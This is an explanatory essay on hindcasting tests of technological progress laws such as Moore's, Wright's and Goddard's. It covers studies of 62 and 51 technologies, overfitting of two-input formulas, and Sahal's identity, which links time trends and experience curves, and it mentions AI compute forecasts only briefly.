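# Testing laws of technological progress against historical data, and what the results mean for AI forecasts

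## The rival laws and how hindcasting tests them

A progress law is a formula that predicts a technology's cost or performance from some other quantity, usually the date or the number of units manufacturers have made. The two best-known examples are Moore's law, which began as a forecast about computer chips, and Wright's law, which began in aircraft factories. Engineers, investors and energy planners use such laws to estimate what a solar panel or a memory chip will cost in ten or twenty years. Researchers test the laws mainly by hindcasting, or backtesting, which means making a forecast using only the data that existed at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. Many AI forecasts extrapolate in the same way. The forecaster plots training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), or some measure of what models can do, against the date and extends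 the line.

The choice of law matters because two laws can fit the past equally well and still predict different futures. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) use solar power as an example in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which compared six laws on the records of 62 technologies. When they wrote, production of solar panels was doubling about every three years, and costs were falling over the long run, despite a rise in the most recent years. If production began to grow faster, costs would also fall faster under Wright's law, which ties cost to the amount produced, but would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law, which ties cost to the calendar. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels needs to know which law is right, and decades of data may not be enough to tell.

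### Unit cost and logarithmic scales

Most tests of progress laws measure progress by unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. This measure is crude because it leaves out other properties, such as a computer's speed, size and storage capacity. Nagy and colleagues also concede that a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate component once called a transistor. But unit cost is available for many technologies and allows comparison between them.

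Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar capacity at 256 dollars in 1956, or about 1,910 dollars in 2013 money, and at 82 cents in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. On an ordinary graph, the last few decades of such a series look flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a fall from 1,000 dollars to 100 takes up as much room as a fall from 10 dollars to 1, and the later changes are visible too.

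Two kinds of decline make straight lines on logarithmic scales. One is exponential decline, in which cost falls by the same proportion every year. For example, a product that costs 100 dollars and gets 20% cheaper every year will cost 80, 64 and then 51 dollars over the next three years. The drops shrink in dollars, but the logarithm of cost plotted against the date is a straight line.

Suppose instead that cost falls by 20% each time the total number of units made doubles. The first unit costs 100 dollars, the second 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. These are the same costs as before, but each drop now follows a doubling of total production rather than a year. Each doubling takes twice as many new units as the last, so cost falls from 100 dollars to 80 after one more unit, but takes eight more to fall from 51 to 41. This relationship between cost and total production is a power law,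 which makes a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

The learning rate, here 20%, is the percentage by which unit cost falls when cumulative production doubles. Older business writers often name a curve by the percentage of unit cost that remains after a doubling, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%.

### The six formulas

In the table below, y is unit cost, t is the date in years, q is production in that year, and x is cumulative production (also called experience), which counts all units made up to and including that year. The constant B sets the level of cost, and m, w and s set how fast it falls.

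| Law | Formula for unit cost y | What the forecaster must know about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | B·exp(−mt) | The date |
| Wright | B·x^(−w) | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged one year | B·(x − q)^(−w) | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | B·q^(−s) | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | B·q^(−s)·(x − q)^(−w) | Annual production and earlier cumulative production |
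| Nordhaus | B·exp(−mt)·x^(−w) | The date and cumulative production |

Taking logarithms turns each formula into a sum. Wright's law, for instance, becomes log y = log B − w·log x. Nagy and colleagues estimate the constants in all six laws by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimises the sum of the squared distances between the fitted values and the data.

Moore's law is now used more broadly than in Moore (1965), *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, which was about the number of components on a chip. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are defective, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000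 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or by 37% a year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965: "Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he had drawn a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

Under the generalised law, the unit cost of any technology, not just chips, falls by a constant percentage each year, though the percentage differs between technologies. Farmer and Lafond describe how people first noticed similar curves for other computer hardware, such as hard drives, whose performance depends on physics unrelated to transistor density, and then for products outside computing. Nagy and colleagues count beer and offshore gas pipelines among the technologies that follow the law at a slower rate. The constant m is close to the yearly percentage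 fall when the fall is small; an m of 0.105 means a fall of 10% a year. The law offers almost no causal explanation, since it treats progress as coming with time, however much anyone spends on research or builds in factories. This makes it convenient for forecasters, who don't have to estimate the future value of its input, time.

Wright's law comes from T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who in 1936 plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. The graphs looked straight on logarithmic scales, and labour per airplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of the B-17 bomber, notes that one of Wright's cases covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. The idea was also older than Wright's paper. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit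 from the Learning Curve*, repeats a report that the commander of the Wright-Patterson air base noticed such patterns in manufacturing in 1925, and Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds them in military procurement at least a decade before 1936.

*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* records that Wright's original hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. Most later work applies the formula to the cost of the latest unit instead. The difference soon stops mattering, because if the average falls as x^(−w), the cost of the latest unit settles at about (1 − w) times the average and falls with the same exponent.

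The learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−w), where w is the exponent in Wright's law. In Mishina's data, the five B-17 bombers that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944, the average was 15,316 hours. Fitting Wright's law to the monthly data gives a w of 0.472, so labour per airplane fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

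The usual causal explanation is learning by doing. Cumulative production stands in for accumulated effort, people learn from each unit, and the formula makes no allowance for forgetting. It is less clear who learns: Mishina describes one reading in which workers on the line acquire skill, and another in which engineers use feedback from the shop floor to redesign the product or the process. Thompson notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright's list of causes included more proficient workers, but also fewer design changes to disrupt them, set-up time spread over more airplanes, and tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that this is very nearly Adam Smith's list of the benefits of dividing labour, which Smith attributed to large-scale production. So even in the founding paper, it is hard to separate the effects of experience from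 those of scale.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also forecast how many units the industry will have made by the target date. Nagy and colleagues include, for completeness, a version lagged by one year. It uses total production up to the end of the previous year, so a forecast one year ahead doesn't require a guess about production.

Charles Goddard, an engineer at Bell Labs, thought that scale alone explained falling costs. In *Debunking the Learning Curve*, Goddard (1982) used data on the American integrated circuit industry to show that every well-behaved learning curve has a matching curve that relates unit cost to annual production, which he called the opportunity curve. He argued that growing demand gives a firm both the opportunity and the money to mechanise and to install equipment that handles larger batches, and that without growth it loses both. He objected that cumulative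 production combines annual production and time into one number and so hides the cause, not that learning curves fit badly. His formula allows unit cost to rise when annual production falls, whereas Wright's law does not, because cumulative production can never fall. With an exponent s of 0.472, halving annual production would raise unit cost by 39%.

The last two laws each combine two inputs. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 specialty chemicals using detailed cost and research records from the large American company that made them. The link between cost and experience was strongest for products on which the company had carried out specific projects, particularly research on the production process. Production experience had mostly not prompted or informed that research. Past output mattered because it was related to the output the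 company expected in future, and a saving on each unit is worth more when there will be many units. The formula named after them in the hindcasting literature leaves out research and multiplies Goddard's term for this year's output by Wright's term for everything made earlier.

In a 2009 paper on the perils of learning models, the economist William Nordhaus combined Moore's term with Wright's, so that some of the decline in cost comes from the passage of time, for example through advances in other industries, and some from production. This is plausible for most technologies and looks like an obvious improvement on choosing one term or the other.

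### One invented technology over ten years

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on the choice. A device costs 100 dollars today, and its cost has been falling by 10% a year. Production started very small long ago and has grown by 25% a year since. Manufacturers made 1,000 units this year, bringing the total to 5,000.

All three single-input laws fit this history perfectly. For Moore's law, m is 0.105. For Wright's law, w is 0.472, the same learning rate as the B-17's. Goddard's s is also 0.472, because under steady growth annual production stays at a fixed fraction of the cumulative total, here a fifth. D. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that steady exponential change in both cost and production always produces this agreement. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, describes a similar imaginary solar industry in which costs fall on a fixed timetable and cheaper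 panels then attract more buyers. Its graph of cost against experience looks exactly like a learning curve.

If production keeps growing by 25% a year, all three laws give a unit cost of 35 dollars in year ten. The table shows the unit cost in dollars if production instead stays flat at 1,000 units a year or grows by 50% a year.

| Year | Moore, either case | Wright, flat production | Goddard, flat production | Wright, 50% growth | Goddard, 50% growth |
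|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 92 | 100 | 88 | 83 |
| 5 | 59 | 72 | 100 | 47 | 38 |
| 10 | 35 | 60 | 100 | 19 | 15 |

If annual production stays flat, costs stop falling at once under Goddard's law. Under Wright's law they keep falling, but more slowly, because the next doubling of cumulative production takes five years and the one after that takes ten. The yearly fall in cost shrinks from 8% in the first year to about 3% in the tenth. Someone who tracked cost only against time would see the trend break, even though the learning rate never changes.

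Telling the laws apart requires long forecasts and technologies whose production changed pace. After one year, the predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law differ by two dollars, which ordinary price fluctuations would easily hide. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 1.7 in the flat case and nearly 1.9 in the fast one.

### Fitting known data and predicting unseen data

A law's forecasting accuracy can be measured only on data that wasn't used to fit it. In an in-sample comparison, a researcher fits each law to a technology's full history and checks which line passes closest to the data, so each formula's constants have been chosen to match the same points used to test it. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn in the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* that the residuals, the distances between the fitted line and the data, are therefore a poor guide to how far off a real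 forecast will be. Farmer and Lafond add that testing on unused data matters most when the model is known to be a simplification, as a formula that reduces an industry to one or two variables certainly is.

Hindcasting supplies such data from the past. For example, another hypothetical device has unit costs of 100, 92, 78, 75 and 64 dollars in the years 2000 to 2004. Its cost in 2009 is 45 dollars, but the researcher sets that figure aside.

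The researcher chooses a date from which to forecast, say the end of 2004, and fits a law to the data up to then. For Moore's law, least squares on the logarithms of cost gives a decline of 10.4% a year. Extending the fitted line to 2009 gives a forecast of 37.5 dollars. The researcher then scores the forecast by its log error, which is the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast. In natural logarithms this is log 45 − log 37.5, or 0.18, so the actual cost was 1.2 times the forecast. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.

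The researcher then moves the forecast's starting date forward to 2005. Suppose the device costs 61 dollars that year. Refitting with this sixth point gives a slower decline of 9.8% a year and a 2009 forecast of 39.5 dollars. The log error is 0.13, at a forecast horizon of four years instead of five. The researcher repeats this for every starting date and every later year on record. A series of 15 annual observations, with the first forecast after the fifth, yields 55 forecasts. These forecasts are not independent, because they share most of their data and one odd year affects many of them.

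Measuring errors in logarithms makes them comparable across products with very different costs. A miss of 10 dollars is small for a product that costs 1,000 dollars but large for one that costs 5. The log error depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the true cost, so forecasts of twice the true cost and half the true cost have errors of the same size, 0.69, with opposite signs.

Researchers differ on how much data to fit and where to start the forecast. Nagy and colleagues fit each law to all the data before the chosen date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, use only the latest six years, which gives them more forecasts from short records but rougher estimates. They also start the forecast from the last observed cost, as Farmer and Lafond do, while Nagy and colleagues start from the fitted line, which may lie above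 or below the latest observation. Solar costs had risen above the long-run trend for a few years, so Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast begins with a sharp one-year drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond report that starting from the last observation is more accurate on average, especially a short way ahead. Nagy and colleagues used the line because people had traditionally presented the laws that way and because it gave more stable errors.

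Laws that depend on production pose a harder problem. To hindcast the 2009 cost from 2004 with Wright's law, a researcher needs cumulative production in 2009, which nobody knew in 2004. Researchers commonly fill in the true figure, as Lafond and colleagues do throughout. This would be unfair in most forecasting work. The online text *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeats the statistician Chatfield's list of unfair ways to improve a forecast, which includes using the known future values of explanatory variables.

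How unfair this is depends on the purpose of the test. Actual production figures are the right ones for testing whether cost and production keep a stable relationship, because errors in predicting production would only obscure the result. But if the aim is to find out how wrong a planner in 2004 would have been, using them makes Wright's and Goddard's laws look too accurate, since the planner would have had to guess production and would have got it partly wrong. Moore's law doesn't use production, so it gets no such advantage. Lafond and colleagues accept that this makes a direct comparison difficult. They recommend Moore's law for forecasting a given year when business goes on as usual, and Wright's law for asking what a policy would achieve, provided that experience actually causes costs to fall.

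### Why an extra parameter can make forecasts worse

Adding an input to a formula can never worsen its least-squares fit to known data, because the method can set the new input's coefficient to zero and recover the simpler law. In practice, even a useless input almost never gets a coefficient of exactly zero, because some of the random variation in the data happens to correlate with it. Overfitting means treating this noise as a pattern, even though it won't repeat in new data.

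Progress laws are especially prone to this because their inputs tend to move together. In the ten-year example, date and cumulative production rose in step, so the Nordhaus formula fits the history perfectly whether time or production accounts for all the decline. It also fits perfectly if cost halves with every doubling of production but rises by 12.5% a year with time. If production then stays flat, these three fits give costs of 35, 60 and 108 dollars in year ten. Mishina describes the same difficulty with annual and cumulative output, the two inputs of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula. In most learning-curve data, both rise throughout, and statistics alone can rarely show which of them brought costs down.

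In real data, the laws' inputs change almost together, and the small differences between them determine the result. For example, the device from the hindcast might have cumulative production of 1,000, 1,270, 1,540, 1,950 and 2,440 units in 2000 to 2004, and 6,500 units by 2009, about 12% less than if the earlier growth had continued. Fitting three laws to the first five years gives the following forecasts for 2009.

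| Law | Sum of squared residuals, 2000–2004 | Forecast for 2009, dollars | Log error (actual cost 45 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 0.0031 | 37.5 | 0.18 |
| Wright | 0.0040 | 40.0 | 0.12 |
| Nordhaus | 0.0017 | 30.0 | 0.41 |

The Nordhaus formula has the best fit by a wide margin and the worst forecast. Its fitted constants make no sense, since they imply that cost falls by 40% a year with time and multiplies by 3.5 with each doubling of production. This happened because, by coincidence, cumulative production and cost were both slightly above their trends in 2001 and both slightly below in 2002. Treating production as raising cost therefore reduced the least-squares residuals, but required an enormous effect of time to compensate. The two errors cancel within the five years used for the fit. By 2009, production had fallen a little behind its trend and they no longer cancelled. The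 shortfall lowered the cost forecast by a fifth, although by Wright's reasoning it should have raised it.

Nagy and colleagues found that the Nordhaus formula fitted known data on real technologies well but produced large and inconsistent errors on unseen data, so they dropped it from their final ranking. They suspect milder overfitting in the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula, whose forecasts got worse at long horizons. Lafond and colleagues conclude from this work that fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse when records are as short as most of these.

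Nearly everyone in the field accepts that several causes lower costs at once, and none of this is evidence against that idea. Farmer and Lafond think methods that draw on production, patents or research spending will probably beat the simple laws eventually. But a formula with two inputs can improve forecasts enough to justify its extra parameter only on histories in which the inputs did not move together. Such histories are scarce. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues collected.

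## Which law forecast best across many technologies

Wright's law gave the best forecasts in the two largest tests of progress laws, but Moore's law came close both times. An earlier, smaller test favoured Wright's law by a wide margin. The three tests used overlapping data, and in all of them the researchers used actual future production to make the Wright's law forecasts.

### The contest over 62 technologies

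Nagy and colleagues took their data from the Performance Curve Database, which they built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market research. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes the 62 technologies as mostly from the energy, chemical and information technology industries. Nagy and colleagues needed a large sample to detect differences between the laws, so they included every technology that had at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and price or cost, and whose unit kept the same function throughout. The series run from 10 to 39 years. Those for aluminium, magnesium, transistors and DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip, are among the longest.

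After dropping the Nordhaus formula, the study hindcast every series with the remaining five laws from every feasible starting year. This produced 7,549 forecast errors for each law, or 37,745 in total. Most of them come from long series. If the first forecast comes after the fifth observation, a 10-year series yields 15 forecasts per law and a 39-year series yields 595.

A plain average of the errors would therefore mostly describe a few long series, and it would mix forecasts one year ahead with forecasts thirty years ahead. Nagy and colleagues instead built a statistical model of the errors. They took the absolute value of each log error, which removes its sign, and then the square root. They had tried a whole family of such transformations, and with the square root a straight line described the growth of errors best. The model for this "root error" is

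root error = a(law) + a(technology) + [b(law) + b(technology)] × h + noise

where h is the forecast horizon in years. Each law has its own intercept, a(law), which is the expected root error at a horizon of zero, and its own slope, b(law), which is the yearly increase. The two technology terms adjust the intercept and slope for each product, since some products are easier to forecast than others whatever the law.

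Fitting a separate intercept and slope for every pairing of law and technology would require 620 parameters. Nagy and colleagues instead use a mixed-effects model, which assumes that the adjustments for individual technologies come from a single normal distribution centred on zero. This cuts the number of parameters to 16. The model also allows for correlation between forecasts of the same series with nearby starting or target dates. Otherwise, thousands of forecasts that largely repeat one another would count as independent evidence, and trivial differences between the laws would look significant.

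The five intercepts lie between 0.16 and 0.19, and the five slopes between 0.024 and 0.028. With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the square root of the error after ten years is 0.42, so the error is 0.176. Nagy and colleagues plot their errors in base-10 logarithms, so the forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Only a few of the gaps between laws are statistically significant at the 5% level, the usual threshold, which equally good laws would cross by chance one time in twenty:

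- Goddard's law has a significantly higher intercept than every other law, so it does worst at short horizons.
- The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula has a significantly steeper slope than Wright's law, lagged Wright and Goddard's law, so it falls behind at long horizons.
- Moore's law has a steeper slope than Wright's law, but the difference sits right at the boundary of significance.

The evidence for ranking Wright's law first is therefore borderline. The test may also have been too conservative, because the model treats two laws' errors on the same technology as unrelated, apart from the technology adjustments that all the laws share. If both laws tend to miss in the same direction in the same years, comparing them forecast by forecast would detect smaller differences.

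The differences between technologies are roughly ten times as spread out as the differences between laws. The technology adjustments range from about −0.10 to 0.17 for the intercept and from about −0.018 to 0.015 for the slope. The table below converts the slopes into approximate errors, with the intercept held at 0.17.

| Case | Slope | Factor missed by after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
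| Law with the lowest slope, average technology | 0.024 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Law with the highest slope, average technology | 0.028 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Average law, technology with the lowest slope | 0.008 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Average law, technology with the highest slope | 0.041 | 2.2 | 9.6 |

Using the worst of the five laws makes forecasts only a little less accurate, but forecasts for an erratic technology may be wrong by a factor of nearly ten after twenty years under any of the laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest technologies to forecast.

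Because the model includes the technology terms, it can produce an error band for a single product. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. Their forecast was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a band from 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a band from 0.4 to 11 cents. The bands show the expected size of the forecast error and are not confidence limits, so costs could well fall outside them.

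Nagy and colleagues take the poor short-term forecasts of Goddard's law as a sign that cumulative production carries information that annual production lacks, and that learning lowers costs in addition to economies of scale. Since the law was not much worse than the others, they think that scale matters too. But the poor short-term forecasts could have a simpler explanation. Annual production fluctuates, and under Goddard's law each fluctuation directly changes the cost forecast, whereas a cumulative total smooths it out. The law could therefore forecast worse at short horizons even if learning had no effect on costs. A better test would use industries whose output shrank, where Goddard's law predicts rising costs, but the database has hardly any.

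### The contest over 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues ran the second comparison a few years later, mostly on data from the same database. They removed near-duplicates, such as extra series on solar panels, and most of the very long series, because those would have produced too many of the forecasts. The remaining 51 technologies had records ranging from 8 years (sorbitol, a sweetener) to 78 years (milk).

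They compared only Wright's law and Moore's law, and fitted both to yearly changes instead of levels. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount each year, plus a random shock. In their version of Wright's law, the logarithm of cost changes by a constant multiple of that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production, plus a random shock. Each law has one constant to estimate, so neither has the advantage of a more flexible formula. One reason for using changes is that two series with steady trends will correlate even if they are unrelated. In about half of the technologies, a standard check on the fit in levels suggested the relationship might be spurious in this way.

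Each forecast used only the latest five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. Lafond and colleagues divided the errors of both laws by the volatility of the technology's cost in the years used for the fit. Without this step, DRAM's errors would far outweigh milk's in any average, because yearly departures from trend are typically about 38% for DRAM and 2% for milk (in logarithms).

The two laws' errors were strongly correlated, and in the vast majority of cases they had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, and Lafond and colleagues put little weight on this advantage. They had expected Wright's law to do better because its forecasts used the true production figures. The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production grew at a fairly steady exponential rate in most of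 these industries.

The laws nearly tie on average, but there are some differences between individual products. The next table shows how much of the yearly change in cost each law leaves unexplained when fitted to a technology's full record. The figures are standard deviations of yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, so 0.10 is roughly 10%.

| Technology | Years of data | Moore | Wright |
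|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium sponge | 18 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| DRAM | 37 | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Beer | 17 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| Polystyrene | 25 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | 0.314 | 0.364 |

Wright's law fits the titanium sponge data clearly better than Moore's law does, while the reverse is true for hard disks. These comparisons use known data rather than forecasts, but they give little reason to expect one law to work better for every technology, even within computing.

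Lafond and colleagues also simulated many data sets in which Wright's law was true and ran the same hindcasts on them. The errors looked like those from the real data, so the real data are compatible with Wright's law. However, the researchers did not check whether data in which experience had no effect on cost would have produced similar errors.

### Why an earlier test found a large gap

Alberth's result differs from the others. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) tested the experience curve, which is Wright's law applied to the total cost or price of a unit instead of the labour needed to make it. Lafond and colleagues report that the 2008 journal version found experience curves "vastly superior" to a time trend.

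Alberth used 12 technologies, including gas turbines, nuclear plants, the Ford Model T, Brazilian ethanol, Sony laser diodes and several plastics. He measured forecast horizons in doublings of cumulative production rather than years. He fitted the curve to the first two data points, forecast the price after one to six more doublings, then added a data point and repeated the process. This gave up to 130 forecasts at a horizon of one doubling, which typically took two to six years.

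The forecasts showed little bias on a logarithmic scale. At six doublings, the average error was about 5%, while a learning rate of 20% would have cut the price by 74%. But only four technologies had records long enough for such forecasts, and an average error near zero shows only that misses in opposite directions cancelled. In dollars, the forecasts were too low on average, because misses that are equal on a logarithmic scale are unequal in dollars. If the forecast is $100, a price of $200 is $100 above it, while a price of $50 is only $50 below.

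Alberth also tried giving more weight to recent years, a milder version of the short windows that Lafond and colleagues used. This generally reduced the bias but spread the individual errors more widely. It improved the forecasts for ethanol, whose price began to fall faster as production grew, but worsened them for gas turbines. He could not tell in advance whether a change of slope was permanent, and for solar panels he still could not tell when his data ended in 2003.

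Several features of this design favor the experience curve over a time trend. Alberth chose technologies that were still growing, some of them extremely fast. Laser diodes, for example, went through more than 13 doublings in 12 years. Cumulative production tends to grow fastest at the start, when the total is small. If a factory makes 100 units in its first year and raises its output by 25% a year, its cumulative production rises by 125% in the second year, from 100 to 225, but by only 69% in the third. If cost follows Wright's law, its decline will slow as well, and a time trend fitted to the early years will predict a decline that is much too fast. An experience curve given the true production figures will predict the slowdown correctly.

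Lafond and colleagues' treatment of the data removes most of this early burst. They estimated production before the records began, since records rarely start with the first unit made, by assuming that output had always grown at its average recorded rate. In the factory example, the estimate would be 100 divided by 0.25, or 400 units. Cumulative production then grows by 25% a year from the start, without the slowdown that a time trend would fail to capture. The assumption is reasonable for a mature chemical but doubtful for a new product. It also gives strange results for products that grow slowly. The estimated exponent for milk is about 2.6, a learning rate of 83%, but at milk's growth rate cumulative production takes about a century to double.

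The findings therefore probably differ because the studies covered different technologies and treated their early years differently, and because Alberth's sample was small. His result may still be a fair guide to young industries whose production grows unevenly, few of which appear in the two larger comparisons.

### How far the sample can be trusted

The three tests are not independent. The published sources that Lafond and colleagues list for the Performance Curve Database include studies of ethanol, gas turbines and chemicals that Alberth had already used. Because the two larger tests use similar data, their agreement mainly shows that the near-tie holds when the statistical method changes.

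Most of the series come from published experience curves. Lafond and colleagues warn that this sample is not representative, but they know of no better one. People tend to draw experience curves for products that became cheaper as output grew, and many products did not. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products that don't follow Wright's law. A product whose cost fell steadily over time but had no clear relation to output would also have made a poor experience curve, so the selection may favour Wright's law over Moore's.

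The second contest used the collection that Farmer and Lafond had assembled, which Our World in Data republishes as *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), but kept only the 53 technologies with a statistically significant rate of improvement. Lafond and colleagues then removed DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The contest therefore compares ways of forecasting how fast costs will fall for products whose costs did fall. It doesn't estimate the chance that a new technology will become cheaper at all.

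Chemicals, plastics and synthetic fibres also make up 36 of the 51 technologies, and much of the data comes from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Low-density polyethylene and aluminium each appear twice, under two names. Many of these chemicals are made from oil and gas, so their costs tend to move together, and a test that treats each product as separate evidence will overstate how much evidence there is. The records from the 1972 book also end before the oil shock of 1973. Only a handful of the series cover electronics, such as transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes.

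Many of the figures are prices, because companies seldom publish their costs. Alberth describes a pattern that the Boston Consulting Group proposed, in which a company keeps the savings from falling costs as profit until competition forces a sudden drop in price. A hindcast that starts just before the drop will miss badly under either law, even if cost followed a smooth curve. The figures for milk and cars measure performance rather than price, and experience with cars is measured by the distance people drove. Lafond and colleagues say that leaving these two out would not change their main results much.

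A later hindcast in the energy sector shows how much the choice of period can matter. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from Wright's law, Moore's law and surveys of experts. The laws' ranges contained the true cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The researchers caution in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that they studied one period and a set of related technologies. Because the technologies are related, the underestimates may amount to little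 more than one independent observation.

### The advantage of knowing future production

The researchers used true future production in their Wright's law forecasts, which affects the ranking of Wright's law and Moore's law more than any of these problems. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 23%, and at the average growth rate in their data, cumulative production rises about 24-fold in ten years. A planner who expected a 12-fold rise would forecast a cost 30% too high, even with the right learning rate. The typical ten-year error in the first contest was a factor of 1.5 from all causes together, and the gap between Wright's law and Moore's law was far smaller than that.

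Alberth reproduces a comparison of old solar price forecasts with the prices that followed. Neither experience curves nor engineers' estimates were very accurate, partly because the forecasters had assumed that recent growth in production, sometimes as high as 50% a year, would continue, and it did not.

The small lead of Wright's law in both comparisons is evidence that it describes a slightly more stable relationship. It doesn't show that a planner would have done better with Wright's law, because a planner would also have had to predict production. Moore's law might well have forecast better if errors in those predictions had been counted, but none of the three tests measured this.

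Later work doesn't always distinguish between the two claims. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of the cost of launching payloads into space, cites the literature as suggesting that Wright's law gives the best forecasts and uses it to project launch costs. In its central scenario, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. That scenario assumes that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average from 2010 to 2025. The study also tries the average growth rates over the past 10 and 30 years, and forecasts payload with a separate statistical model. The accuracy of Wright's law in the hindcasts doesn't indicate how accurate those payload forecasts will be.

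## Why the time and experience laws make nearly the same forecasts

Moore's law and Wright's law make nearly the same forecasts because experience grew steadily in most of the industries tested. While that growth lasts, simple algebra turns either law into the other. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* credits this observation to the political scientist Devendra Sahal.

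### Sahal's identity

Let μ be the yearly fall in the logarithm of unit cost (the constant m in Moore's law) and r the yearly rise in the logarithm of experience. If both are constant, unit cost y and experience x follow

y = y₀·exp(−μt)

x = x₀·exp(rt)

where y₀ and x₀ are the starting values. Taking logarithms of the second equation gives log(x/x₀) = rt, so the date is

t = log(x/x₀) / r

Substituting this for t in the first equation removes the date altogether:

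y = y₀·exp(−(μ/r)·log(x/x₀)) = y₀·(x/x₀)^(−μ/r)

If experience grows exponentially at a steady rate r and cost falls exponentially at a steady rate μ, cost follows Wright's law with the exponent w = μ/r. Steady growth makes experience double at equal intervals, so a cost that falls by a constant percentage each year also falls by a constant percentage with each doubling. Lafond and colleagues estimate r at 0.318 for solar panels, which means experience doubled about every 2.2 years. With μ at 0.121, the learning rate, or the percentage fall in cost per doubling, was 23%.

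Wright's law and steady growth in experience also imply Moore's law, and the two laws together imply steady growth in experience. None of these steps uses any fact about learning, so x could be any quantity that grows exponentially.

In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) compared the performance of 28 kinds of technology with the number of patents in each, and for integrated circuits also with production and revenue. Sahal's identity was accurate when the fitted lines for performance against time, effort against time and performance against effort each accounted for more than 70% of the variation. Using a different measure of effort changed r and w but not the rate of improvement over time, as the identity implies.

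An exponential trend in time fitted performance well in all 28 cases, but the patent curve explained less than half of the variation in nine of them. In the working paper of the same title, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) reported that Sahal's identity gave poor estimates where patents did not grow exponentially, while Moore's law still held. They concluded that Moore's law better describes long-term change across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in one factory. This is weaker evidence against Wright's law than it looks, because patents don't measure units produced and only integrated circuits had production data.

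### Estimates for real technologies

Nagy and colleagues checked the identity by estimating μ, r and w separately for each of their 62 technologies, and found that w was close to μ/r. Lafond and colleagues found the same for their 51 technologies, using yearly changes. This agreement doesn't favour either law, because w has to be close to μ/r if costs and experience both follow nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, whatever caused the lines.

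The table compares the two for five technologies. Its last column shows roughly what w would have been if cost had depended only on the date.

| Technology | μ | r | μ/r | Fitted w | w if cost followed only the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.82 |
| Solar panels | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.32 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.099 | 0.241 | 0.411 | 0.382 | 0.25 |
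| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.214 | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.19 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 0.06 |

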